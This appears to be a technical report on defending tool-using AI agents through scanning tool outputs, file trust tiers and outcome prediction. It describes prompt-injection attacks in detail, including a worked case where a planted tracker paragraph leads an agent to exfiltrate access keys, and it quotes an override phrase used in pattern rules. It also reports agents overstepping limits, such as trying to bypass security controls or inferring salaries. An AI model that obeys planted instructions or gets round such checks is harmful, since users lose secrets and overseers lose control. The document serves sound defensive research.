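# Three security designs for tool-using AI agents: scanning tool outputs on entry, dividing files by trust, and predicting an action's effects before it runs

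## Where a tool-using agent can be attacked and where the three defences act

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses a tool, such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line, reads what the tool returns, and repeats this until it finishes a task. In March 2026, Anthropic told the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation that the term has no settled definition yet, and loosely defined an agent as a system that can determine what actions to take and then take them (Anthropic, 2026). Manipulating an agent can do more harm than manipulating a chatbot because an agent can delete files, publish code or send money, rather than just give a bad answer.

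Three proposed defences act at different points in an agent's work. Just-in-time scanning checks what a tool returns before the model reads it. Trust tiers sort files by who could have written their contents and set rules for what may flow from one tier to another. Outcome prediction works out what an action would change before the change becomes final. Each defence has its own literature, and a developer could adopt any one alone. Comparing them requires knowing how the agent's loop runs and where text from strangers enters it.

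### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) is a first-hand account of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Much of an agent is ordinary software around the model. This software, called the harness, assembles the text for the model, runs the tools and keeps the loop going.

Suppose a user asks why a test fails. The harness adds the request to the context, which is all the text the model reads before its next step. The context already holds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and a note on the working directory. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a short structured request such as a command to print a file. The harness, not the model, executes the call. It then appends the tool output (such as the file's contents, a web page or an error message) to the context and queries the model again. This repeats until the model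 writes a final answer to the user.

Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one such turn. Each new prompt in Codex contains the whole of the previous one, so a sentence that arrived with the third tool output is still in the context at the thirtieth, unless the harness has condensed the conversation. Codex also gathers "user instructions" from several sources and inserts them before the user's message, under the same role label. Anyone who can write to one of those sources can therefore give the model instructions labelled as the user's.

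### Instructions and data in one stream

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content the agent will read while doing a user's task. The attacker needs no access to the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may well do so.

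SQL is a language for querying databases. Attackers used to type fragments of it into web forms, and databases executed them. Parameterised queries solved this problem by having the programmer set the query's structure first, so that the database can treat the visitor's input only as a value. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this is possible because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, whereas natural language has no such grammar. A language model takes in one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. David C argues that nothing in this operation treats one part of the sequence as a command and another as material to work on.

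Developers use tags to mark which text in the context comes from the user and which from a tool, and they train the model to give tool text less authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how a model represents these tags internally. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained simple classifiers to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Then they applied the classifiers to text whose style and tag disagreed. The classifiers mostly followed the style, so text that sounded like a user registered as user text even under a tool tag. This matters because an attacker cannot change the tag but fully controls the style.

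Models don't obey every planted sentence. Training helps, and so do delimiters and warnings, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates as useful practice but not a hard boundary. But no part of the model guarantees a refusal. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. He recommends ordinary, non-model safeguards on what the system can do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* goes further and argues that the separation cannot exist inside the model, so something outside must enforce it. That seems fair for the models that agents run on today but too strong as a claim about all possible models, since researchers are working on architectures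 with typed regions of context.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent can cause harm without reading any hostile text. Anthropic describes an agent told to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The agent takes this to mean emails in either group, but the user meant only those in both. If the mailbox holds 400 emails from the last month and 900 from that person, with 30 in both groups, the user expects to lose 30 emails and loses 1,270. The agent's reading is, if anything, the more literal one, so the agent has not obviously malfunctioned.

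In another of Anthropic's cases, an agent without email access finds that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invite. In a third, an agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budget documents and offer letters that it is allowed to read. Each agent stays within its permissions and pursues the goal it was given. Anthropic criticises US government guidance for having no category for this, because the guidance covers only outside attackers and people who misuse the system on purpose. Anderson (1972), by contrast, objected in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, that designers had planned only for accidents and never for malice. A defence for agents has to handle both malice and unintended harm.

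### A running example

The following invented case recurs in later sections.

1. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug described in an issue on the project's public tracker, where any visitor can post.
2. The agent fetches the issue. Below a genuine error report stands a paragraph in the tone of a project maintainer. It claims that every release now requires a certain diagnostic command, and that agents should record this in the project's notes file.
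3. The agent fixes the bug and adds the line to the notes file, which the harness loads as instructions at the start of every session.
4. The developer looks over the bug fix, finds it good and closes the session.
5. Two weeks later a colleague asks the agent to prepare a release. The harness loads the notes, the agent takes the line for a team rule and runs the command, and the command downloads a script that sends the colleague's access keys to the attacker.

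Two papers describe similar cases. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) starts from a setup guide that leads an agent to install a hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone commits code. The hook then tries to send out a private key. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a web document that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and influences an unrelated session weeks later. By then, as Anthropic says of such memory poisoning, the inputs "were scanned and cleared long ago". The later session also has little basis for judging the stored text. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) points out that a model cannot verify, from text that reaches it through memory, whether a claim of authority in that text is genuine.

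Scanning acts at step 2, after the tracker returns the issue and before the text enters the context. The scanner, which can be a set of rules or a second model, passes, blocks or rewrites the text. Removing the planted paragraph stops the attack. If the scanner misses it, it may not be able to catch it later. In a harness built like Codex, the harness inserts the notes at step 5 without a tool call, so a scanner attached only to tool outputs never receives them.

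Trust tiers act at steps 3 and 5, however the attacker phrased the paragraph. When the agent writes the note at step 3, it has already read text from a public tracker, so a rule could block the write or mark the notes file as less trusted. When the next session opens at step 5, the harness could avoid loading a less trusted file as instructions.

Outcome prediction acts before the command at step 5 runs. The harness might run the command on a copy of the system or have a model forecast its effects, and either method could reveal the transfer of keys. The harness could also check the file write at step 3, but the predicted outcome would be a text file that grows by one line. Hempel and colleagues regard this as the structural difficulty of judging single actions, because legitimate work and the start of an attack often look alike until later evidence distinguishes them.

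### The reference monitor and the timing gap

It matters whether such a check is a gate, whose result decides whether the action runs, or a warning that the model can ignore. The standard for gates in computer security is the reference monitor, for which Anderson's study is an early source. A reference monitor must be invoked every time, tamper-proof, and small enough for people to verify.

*Causality Laundering* (2026) applies the three requirements to a monitor that sits as a proxy between the agent and its tools. Every tool call must pass through the proxy. The proxy runs as a separate process, so the agent cannot edit its rules. Its checks are deterministic, and an engineer can test each one in isolation.

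It is hard to ensure that a monitor is always invoked. Hempel and colleagues object that a monitor placed at the tools covers only the actions an agent declares. An agent can write and run a script, which may then open files and network connections without any further tool call. They therefore put their monitor at the edge of a virtual machine, which every file and network operation has to cross. Codex has a milder form of this gap. According to Bolin, its sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex, and tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits.

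A scanner or forecaster that is itself a language model has trouble meeting the third requirement, since nobody knows how to verify one. It also reads untrusted text, so it can itself be a target for injection. Hempel and colleagues still use a model as a judge, but they keep it outside the trusted core and let it decide only cases that fixed rules leave open. Even a flawless monitor cannot enforce a requirement missing from its policy, a limit that *Agenra* (2026) states explicitly.

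A sound check can still fail if the condition it verified changes before the system acts, a problem called a time-of-check-to-time-of-use gap. In the classic operating-system attack, the attacker swaps a file after the permission check but before the program opens it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) identifies the same gap between an agent's successive tool calls, which do not run as one indivisible step. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a browser case, in which a page changes between an agent's plan and its click.

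All three defences must handle content that changes after it is checked. A scanner may clear a page that has changed by the time the agent fetches it again. A file may change after the harness has looked up its trust tier. In the running example, the attacker's server could supply a harmless script to a trial run and the malicious one afterwards. The planted note poses a related but different problem. Its text stays the same, but its role changes from a stranger's post on a tracker at step 2 to an instruction at step 5.

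### Which harms each defence could stop

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, divide each step of an agent into reasoning, constructing an action and executing it, and argue that an attacker has to corrupt one of these. Their division reveals two harms that the running example does not cover. Slanted text can distort the agent's reasoning without containing any instruction, as when a paper under review contains praise for itself and the reviewing agent gives it a higher score. A tool can also do things its description does not mention. The table adds these harms to the cases above and shows what each defence could do if it worked as intended.

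| Harm | Scanning on entry | Trust tiers for files | Outcome prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction, obeyed in the same session | Yes, if the scanner recognises it | Only if reading the text also restricts what the agent may do next | Yes, if the effect is visible |
| Planted instruction, saved and obeyed later | Yes, at the first reading | Yes, whatever the wording | At the later command, hardly at the file write |
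| Slanted text without an instruction | Hardly | No | No, where the only result is an opinion |
| Tool with undeclared behaviour | Only for the text it returns | Only for files it writes under the same rules | Yes, if the trial includes the tool's own effects |
| Misread request, no attacker | No | No, if the user may change the files concerned | Yes, if someone compares the effect with what the user meant |

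In theory, outcome prediction covers the most, and it is the only one of the three defences that offers much against the misread request. But the condition in that last cell is hard to meet. Even a perfect forecast for the mailbox, "1,270 messages will go", helps only if the user sees the number or the checker can otherwise learn that the user meant 30. Prediction also doesn't help when an agent infers salaries from documents it is allowed to open, because no file changes.

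Trust tiers can give a firm answer without analysing the text, so they cannot distinguish a useful note from a harmful one if both came from the tracker. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) similarly criticises operating-system access controls in general for being static and lacking context or intent. On scanning, Qu and colleagues write that detection methods partly protect against injected instructions and the data leaks these trigger, but do not guarantee that a detector will find every one.

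### The basic measures

Experiments on these defences mostly report three numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the defence flags. Task utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes with the defence switched on. Each number means little alone, because a defence that blocks every action reduces both attack success and task utility to zero.

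Small error rates add up over a long session. If a scanner flags 1 per cent of harmless outputs and an agent makes 200 tool calls, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. Suppose also that one output in 10,000 carries an attack and the scanner catches nine attacks in ten. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is then real, and a person reviewing them will probably stop looking. Repeated attempts also help an attacker. An attack that works 2 per cent of the time has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts, and an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, should do better.

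An attack success rate also depends on what the experimenter counts and for how long. It excludes the misread deletion request, which involves no attacker. In the running example, a test that ended with the first session would record a failed attack because the bug was fixed and no keys were stolen, even though the planted line remained in the notes file. Chu surveyed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that evaluated attacks carried across sessions.

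## How scanning tool outputs on entry works

In the running example, the agent requests an issue from the project's tracker, which returns an error report with a planted paragraph below it. The harness receives this text before the model reads it, and just-in-time scanning checks it at that point. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) calls the design a "Tool-Result Boundary Gate" and lists four research prototypes that adopted it between April and July 2026 without a common name for it. Intercepting the output is fairly simple, but it is much harder to define what the scanner should count as an attack and to keep it from blocking harmless work.

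### From the returned value to a verdict

The harness first intercepts everything the tool returns, including error messages. It then normalises the text, because an attacker can hide an instruction from people or simple scanners while leaving it readable to the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives white text on a white background and comments in a page's HTML as examples. Munirathinam adds encoded text and letters swapped for look-alikes from another alphabet. Normalising means decoding any encoded text, stripping the markup and restoring the ordinary letters.

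If the scanner reads a cleaned copy of a tool output but the harness passes the original to the model, the model receives the removed text unscanned. Passing on the cleaned copy avoids this but can interfere with the task, since the user may want the model to fix an HTML comment that the cleaning removed.

Next, the scanner splits long outputs into paragraphs or sentences and scores each one. One planted sentence hardly changes the score of a forty-page document, but it can largely determine the score of its own paragraph. However, an attacker can try to avoid detection by spreading an instruction over several pieces or several tool outputs.

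The scanner scores each piece of tool output, and the harness compares the score with a threshold. The harness may then pass the output, block it and return an error instead, rewrite it, or escalate it to a slower scanner or a person. It can also pass the text with a warning, but then the check no longer prevents anything by itself, because the model decides how to treat the text. When output is blocked, the agent reads the error and may look for a way around it. *No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from OpenAI in which a coding agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried to bypass the security controls.

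### Why the check belongs at entry

A developer could instead vet each tool once, before installing it. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents SandScope, an auditor that does this for tools using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. SandScope plants distinctive marker strings in environment variables, files and tool arguments, runs the tool, and looks for the markers in the text that a model would read. If a marker appears there, the tool can carry material from these sources into the model's context.

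Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of a marker proves little. SandScope completed basic runs for only 35 of 100 code repositories, and a deeper pass over those 35 found markers in the outputs of 12. SandScope avoids tools whose names suggest deleting or writing, and it can miss behaviour that appears only after a login or in a realistic workspace.

Even a perfect audit would not stop the attack in the running example. The tracker tool works as intended when it returns what visitors post, and the attacker can post the paragraph months after the audit. Tools can also change after an audit. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, mention "rug-pull" attacks, in which a publisher waits until users trust a tool and then pushes a malicious update. Scanning a file when someone first saves it has the same weakness, because anyone with write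 access can edit it before the agent opens it.

A scanner at entry checks the text just before the model reads it, so the text can't change between the scan and that reading. Each later fetch needs a new scan unless a stored fingerprint shows that the text is identical. Even then, the old result may not apply if the scanner judged the text against a user's request that has since changed.

### What each type of scanner reads

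Pattern rules search for known phrases, such as "ignore your previous instructions". They run in less than a millisecond, and an engineer can read every rule. Munirathinam notes that the rules miss paraphrases and attacks in languages other than English. One of his test sentences asks the model to display its standing instructions "so the auditor can verify the configuration", which reads like ordinary office mail.

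Small classifiers learn from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, for example, comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, far fewer than the model that runs the agent. These classifiers handle paraphrase better, but according to Munirathinam they often flag innocent text about attacks. This is a common problem for coding agents, since a bug report about an injection flaw will probably quote an injection.

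Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AlignSentinel* that many detectors test for the wrong thing, the presence of an instruction. In their example, a writing assistant calls a grammar checker, which returns "use active voice for clarity". That instruction is what the user wanted. They therefore sort tool outputs into three classes: those whose instructions conflict with the user's task, those whose instructions support it, and those without instructions. A scanner must also read the user's request to tell the first two classes apart.

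Felendler and colleagues propose using a separate language model to judge tool outputs for agents that write a whole program to call their tools, instead of calling them one by one. In one of their attacks, a database tool raises an error containing an instruction to create an administrator account with full access. The agent reads the error, rewrites its program and creates the account. The proposed defence, a "semantic gate", gives the final result or the error message to the judge before the agent reads it. The judge checks whether the result fits the user's request and the program that ran, and whether the text contains instructions. If it finds a mismatch or an embedded instruction, the gate keeps the text out of the agent's context. An earlier gate checks tool names and descriptions, and if they look suspicious, it halts and alerts the user.

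The gate blocked the attacks in the paper's trials, but those trials did not include an attacker who knew about it. In these agents, a program can also pass one tool's result directly to the next tool without the result entering the context. The gate misses these intermediate results because it scans only the program's final output.

A judge model's verdict depends heavily on its instructions, so *AgentWatcher* (2026) gives its monitor model written rules. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) instead tests how a model behaves. Its CheckTool module shows the output to a model and checks whether the model responds with a tool call. If it does, the module rejects the output or asks the model to cut the part that triggered the call. This test makes sense for an email that the user wants summarised, but less so in coding, where an error log should lead to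 another tool call. It also misses planted claims that change the summary without triggering a tool call.

Probes read the agent model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies linear probes, which multiply these numbers by learned weights and add the results to get a score. They add little computation because the model does most of it anyway. Jia and colleagues instead use attention, a measure of how strongly the model connects one token with another. In their examples, the model connects tool text less strongly to the user's request when that text contains a conflicting instruction.

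Different internal signals can measure different things. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) found that attention-based signals were better at detecting attacks that succeeded, while probes for the presence of an injection were often better at detecting attacks that failed. A scanner that flagged only attacks likely to succeed would interrupt the agent less, but it would leave the other injections in the context, where the model might still follow them at a later step.

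A probe can check text only after the model has processed it, because the activations don't exist until then. Kale and Vishwanath read the activations at the last token before the agent's reply. The gate therefore stops the model from acting on the text, and the harness has to remove the text from the context and run the model again. *DriftNet* (2026) points out that every method of this kind needs access to the model's internals. A developer who rents a closed model therefore has to rely on the provider to run the probe.

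Sanitizers remove or rewrite the suspect part and let the rest through, so the agent still gets its error report. Some use fixed rules, like the one in *SPILLWAY* (2026) that replaces suspect text with an inert placeholder. CommandSans, as *PARSE* (2026) describes it, labels text token by token and removes only instructions aimed at AI systems. It may well remove the planted line telling agents to update the notes file, but could miss the same line addressed to "all contributors". *PARSE* also suggests that legal or managerial wording such as "shall" might trigger CommandSans by mistake, though this has not been tested.

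SONAR, the method in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026), scores how far each sentence in a tool output agrees with or contradicts the user's instruction. It cuts the sentences with the worst scores, along with any neighbours that also fit the instruction poorly. If no sentence scores unusually badly, it starts from the worst one anyway, so it seems to cut something from every text. It should probably run only on text that a detector has already flagged.

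Other sanitizers use a model to write a clean version of the tool output. *CausalArmor* (2026) gives this model the user's request, the tool's name and the output, and instructs it to return only the relevant facts. *VIGIL* (2026) rewrites tool descriptions in a similar way, turning a command to run a certain tool first into a neutral statement of what the tool does. Rewriting can corrupt details that must stay exact, such as file paths and line numbers, and the agent never sees the original. An attacker who steers the rewriting model can also control the text the agent receives.

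### False alarms over a long task

The figures that follow are illustrations, not measurements. If the scanner flags a share f of harmless outputs and its errors are independent, the chance that it blocks a task with n such outputs at least once is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f at 1 per cent, the 87 per cent given earlier for 200 outputs falls to 63 per cent for 100 outputs and 26 per cent for 30. Such values of n are realistic because, as Felendler and colleagues report, agents that call their tools one at a time often need dozens of turns.

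In practice the errors are not independent. A repository full of setup guides might trigger the scanner repeatedly, while a spreadsheet task never does. For the same average f, this clustering means the scanner interrupts fewer tasks than the formula predicts. But it would interrupt the same users nearly every time, and they are the most likely to switch it off.

Most alarms are also false when attacks are rare. If f is still 1 per cent, the scanner still catches 90 per cent of injections, and one output in 10,000 contains an injection, only 0.9 per cent of alarms are real. For half of them to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.009 per cent, or one false alarm in 11,000 harmless outputs. Measuring such a low rate is laborious, because a developer needs about 110,000 outputs known to be harmless to see ten false alarms.

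The result depends strongly on how common attacks are, which surely differs between an agent that reads public web pages and one that reads a company's own database. In one calculation, Kale and Vishwanath assume that 1 per cent of outputs are attacks. At that rate, nearly half of the same scanner's alarms would be real.

A developer can choose f to some extent. Kale and Vishwanath set one threshold so that their probe flags 1 per cent of an application's own normal outputs, which requires no examples of attacks. The share of attacks caught then depends on how well the probe separates attacks from normal outputs. They also warn that a probe can learn the wrong cue. Probes trained in the usual way flagged most harmless text that had the format of an injection.

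Munirathinam warns that false alarms silently break the agent's usefulness. If a sanitizer deletes the one paragraph that explains a bug, no error appears, so the developer may not notice why the agent does a worse job.

### Cheap scanners first

Running a compute-heavy scanner on every output would be slow. Kale and Vishwanath report that a language-model detector takes about a second per item, so a task with 100 outputs would take well over a minute longer. Developers therefore combine scanners, starting with the one that needs the least compute.

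*ElephantBroker* (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026) describes an open-source system for managing an agent's memory and context, with six scanning tiers ordered by the computation they need. The first checks text against about 200 patterns. The second runs statistical checks for oddities such as unusual encodings or many instruction-like phrases, and the third uses trained classifiers, which take about 100 milliseconds. The fourth validates the structure of the model's own outputs, the fifth looks for manipulation over several turns of a conversation, and the sixth plants traceable strings in stored content to reveal leaks. The fourth and sixth tiers therefore do not check text on entry.

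ElephantBroker stops scanning early when a tier detects an attack with high confidence. This saves no work on harmless outputs, which are the majority, because they set off no tier and so go through every active one. Kale and Vishwanath describe the opposite arrangement, in which only outputs flagged by the first filter go on to a slower check. Most harmless outputs then skip the slower check, but so does any attack that the first filter misses.

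The table compares the two arrangements using two scanners that each catch 90 per cent of attacks and flag 1 per cent of harmless outputs. It still assumes one injection in 10,000 outputs, and also assumes that the scanners' errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Attacks caught | Harmless outputs blocked | Tasks of 100 outputs interrupted | Alarms that are real | Outputs the second scanner reads, per million |
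|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scanner | 90% | 1% | 63% | 0.9% | none |
| Either scanner can block | 99% | 2% | 87% | 0.5% | about 990,000 |
| Both must agree | 81% | 0.01% | 1% | 45% | about 10,000 |

Requiring agreement looks far better for everyday use, but it misses almost twice as many attacks. The independence assumption makes both arrangements look better than they are, because both scanners are likely to flag a README full of commands and to miss a well-disguised attack. A second scanner helps most when it reads something the first one didn't, such as the user's request.

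When a scanner flags a tool output, ElephantBroker also skips extracting facts from it for long-term storage, so a detected injection cannot return from memory in a later session. Lupascu and Lupascu confirmed with software tests that the system detects known patterns and keeps flagged outputs out of storage, but they did not measure how well it works against real attacks.

### What the text cannot reveal

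Some legitimate outputs contain instructions that the agent has to follow. In one of the tasks Mavali and colleagues built around this problem, the user asks the agent to recover records from a database. A file in the workspace explains that the database's log is corrupted and must be repaired first. The file also asks the agent to save the operating system's kernel version, which has nothing to do with the request. A scanner that removes both instructions prevents the unwanted action but also keeps the agent from completing the task. In their tests with GPT-5.4 mini, one sanitizer cut the rate of unwanted actions from 65 to 3 per cent and the rate of solved tasks from 36 to 1 per cent.

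A judge that is given the request can do better in clear cases like this one. The paragraph in the running example is harder to classify, because projects have release rules and maintainers announce them on trackers. Whether the rule is real depends on who wrote it, which the judge can't determine from the wording.

A tool output can also contain false data without any instruction. In another attack by Felendler and colleagues, a tool returns the wrong person's passkey, and the agent then reports which doors that person can open. The passkey has the right format and answers the question asked, so a scanner would need a second source to find the error.

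Scanning also can't prevent the action that produced the output. If an agent calls a payment tool and the tool returns a receipt, the payment has already been made when the scanner reads the receipt. If the scanner blocks the receipt and the agent sees an error instead, the agent may well pay again. A harness should probably treat the results of actions differently from the results of reading, and always tell the agent that the action took place, even when it withholds the rest of the text.

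### Conditions the design depends on

The scanner has to cover every path into the context, including notes files, stored memories, tool descriptions and messages from other agents. It also has to be running. ElephantBroker skips any tier whose software library is missing and logs a warning. This keeps the agent working, but a faulty installation can leave the scanner without its classifier. To meet Anderson's requirement that a monitor act every time, ElephantBroker would have to block the output when a tier is missing.

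A model that scans hostile text should have no tools, and it should answer only with a fixed verdict such as "pass" or "block". An attacker who fools it can then cause only a wrong verdict. A sanitizer that rewrites the text cannot be limited to fixed verdicts, because it outputs free text that the agent then reads.

The false-positive rate has to be very low on the outputs the agent reads. A published benchmark can't establish that for a particular company's documents, so the developer has to measure the rate on the agent's own traffic and measure it again when the tools change. A probe needs retraining whenever the agent's model changes, because it takes that model's activations as input.

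Each of these scanners will miss some injected text, so the harness also needs to limit what the agent can do after reading it. Munirathinam, who develops a scanner himself, considers such limits the strongest protection available for tool-using agents.

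## How files can be divided by trust

Trust tiers depend on who could have written a file, so they can stop the planted paragraph in the running example even if a scanner classifies it as a genuine release rule. The rules are simple enough to prove things about. Their weakness is that they interfere with ordinary work, because an agent often needs to read text from strangers to do its job.

### An integrity rule from 1977

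Kenneth Biba set out the underlying model in a 1977 report for the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation. In this model, every program and piece of data has an integrity level. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, sums up the strict version as no reading down and no writing up. A program may read only data at its own level or above, and write only to data at its own level or below. Under these rules, a coding agent with a high integrity level could never open the public tracker.

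The low-water-mark version lets a program read anything, but the program drops to the level of the least trusted data it has read. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) builds on this version for agents. Its rule that only an owner may raise the level of data comes from the research operating systems HiStar (2006) and Flume (2007), which label every object and control the data flow between labels. According to the paper, agents bring two complications that those systems did not face: an untrusted model produces much of the data, and checkpoints restore old states.

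The low-water-mark rule suits agents because it treats reading as the dangerous step. Access control traditionally protects integrity by restricting writes, but Zha and Wang (2026) argue in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* that reads can be the greater threat to an agent, because hostile text influences the component that chooses the next action.

### The rules for an agent

Let ℓ(f) be the trust level of file f, and let L be the trust level of the session, which starts at the highest level. Tool outputs count as files.

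1. When the agent reads f, the harness sets L to min(L, ℓ(f)).
2. The agent may write to f only if ℓ(f) ≤ L. A new file gets level L.
3. The harness loads f as instructions, or executes it, only if ℓ(f) is at or above a threshold.

Under these rules, no file ever contains material from a source below the file's own level. Suppose this property holds before the agent writes to a file g. Rule 2 requires ℓ(g) ≤ L, and because of rule 1, L is no higher than the level of anything the agent has read. Everything that could have influenced the new text therefore comes from level ℓ(g) or above, so the property still holds after the write. The argument works even if the attacker has completely fooled the model. It depends on the initial levels being right, the harness observing every read and write, and each session starting with an empty context.

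In the running example, tier 2 holds the maintainers' instructions, tier 1 holds the project's code, and tier 0 holds everything from outside. The harness loads only tier 2 files as instructions and executes only files in tiers 1 and 2.

| Step | What happens | Session level | Harness's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The session opens with the notes file and the developer's request | 2 | Allows it |
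| 2 | The agent fetches the issue from the tracker | 0 | Allows it and lowers the level |
| 3 | The agent tries to add the planted line to the notes file | 0 | Refuses |
| 3 | The agent tries to fix the bug in the source code | 0 | Refuses |
| 3 | The agent writes its proposed fix to a new file | 0 | Allows it, and the file gets tier 0 |
| 5 | The colleague's session loads the notes file | 2 | Allows it, and the planted line is absent |
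| 5 | Any session that downloads the attacker's script tries to run it | 0 | Refuses |

The rules stop the attack even if no one recognises it, but they also stop the session from applying the bug fix. Once the session has read the tracker, it can no longer edit any trusted file, so it can only leave a proposed fix for the developer to review and apply.

If the harness instead allowed the write and lowered the notes file to tier 0, any visitor to the tracker could disable the team's notes, so it seems better to refuse the write or send it to a separate file.

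The rules also protect integrity but not secrets. At level 0, the session may still read access keys and send them to an outside server, because sending counts as writing to something at the bottom level. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a system, SEAgent, that also labels data as general or personal. One of its rules blocks outgoing email once the agent has read highly sensitive personal data.

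### What one untrusted read costs

Trojan Hippo, a benchmark for attacks that lie dormant in an agent's memory, includes a session-wide rule called "provable policy". The rule marks a session as untrusted as soon as the agent reads email or recalls untrusted memory, and then blocks outgoing messages. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the rule in *PerMIT* on seven kinds of legitimate task. On four models with a searchable memory, average utility was 47 to 67 per cent, compared with 68 to 99 per cent without a defence. With every model and type of memory, the agent failed at least one kind of task completely, so the harmonic mean was zero.

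The policy also failed to stop some attacks. With the model GLM-5, two of twenty succeeded in each of two memory configurations. Jiang and colleagues inspected the code and found that the email search tool marked the session as untrusted in one component, but the component guarding outgoing mail kept a separate record that still listed it as trusted.

An agent can recover from an untrusted read by starting a new session at the top trust level. Ji and colleagues explain that the harness must also clear the context, because otherwise an instruction planted earlier stays there and the harness treats its effects as trusted. If the harness keeps both the context and the lowered level, a web search in one task can block an unrelated task later. SEAgent clears the context and resets the level after each user request, then restores the earlier entries that the next request needs, along with a record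 of where each came from.

### Keeping untrusted text from the planner

A harness can avoid lowering the session's trust level by splitting the agent into two models. A privileged model plans the task and calls tools but never reads untrusted content, while a quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) traces this design to a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison.

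The planner still has to refer to things it cannot read. In PerMIT, the memory system that Jiang and colleagues built, it uses opaque handles, which reveal nothing about the content. Suppose the user wants to email a relative a dentist's phone number that the agent found on a web page weeks ago. The planner asks the quarantined reader for the number, receives a handle and puts it in the email body. The harness inserts the actual text only when it runs the approved call. The planner gets the same handle whether the reader found a number, found nothing or crashed, because an attacker could use different replies to send the planner a signal.

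Hiding the text protects the plan but not necessarily the values in it. Ji and colleagues attacked CaMeL, an earlier two-model design that fixes the sequence of tool calls before reading any data. In their test, a homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the house, using the ID in a recent message. The attacker had added a different ID to the message, so the agent followed the correct plan but gave access to the wrong person. Limiting the reader to very short answers doesn't fully solve this. Seip and colleagues argue that a single bit can be enough, since a yes or no may decide which branch of the plan the agent follows.

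Handles also suit some tasks better than others. An agent can pass on a phone number without reading it, but it can hardly fix a bug without reading the description. In tests with one model, a version of CaMeL for agents that operate a screen completed 18.5 per cent of tasks on one benchmark. Seip and colleagues' system, which can release untrusted values to the planner after checking them, completed 86.2 per cent, and no attack succeeded.

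### Endorsement

Releasing a value in this way is called endorsement, a deliberate decision made outside the model to raise data to a higher trust level. In PerMIT, the user makes this decision at a confirmation gate, which shows the exact text, its source, the user's original request and the tool that would receive the text. If the user accepts, the harness creates a trusted copy and leaves the untrusted original unchanged. The agent can later reuse that exact text with that tool without asking again.

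The approval isn't limited to a particular purpose or combination of values, so the agent could later put two separately approved values into one harmful call. For consequential actions, TMA-NM, the system Louck proposes, uses a single-use token tied to the tool, the value, the amount and the time. This narrower approval prevents anyone from redirecting an approved payment to another account.

In the running example, a gate might show the developer the new line for the notes file and name the public tracker as its source. This would warn the developer better than in the original scenario, where they look only at the bug fix. But if the developer accepts the line, it becomes a trusted instruction, and the rules let the attack proceed.

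Frequent requests make such a mistake more likely, because people stop reading them carefully. Jiang and colleagues used models to answer the requests and counted 98 to 125 requests per configuration over 120 simple, harmless checks, or about one per check.

Automatic checks can take over some decisions, provided the untrusted text can't influence the check. In an example from Seip and colleagues, the user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. A component that hasn't seen this name works out the expected name from trusted sources, and ordinary code compares the two. Asking a second model whether "termcolor" is the right package would be unsafe, because an attacker could choose a name that contains an instruction to that model. With the comparison, the attacker can cause a mismatch but can't get a value of their choice accepted.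 This method works only if the answer can be worked out from trusted sources, which probably couldn't describe a newly reported bug.

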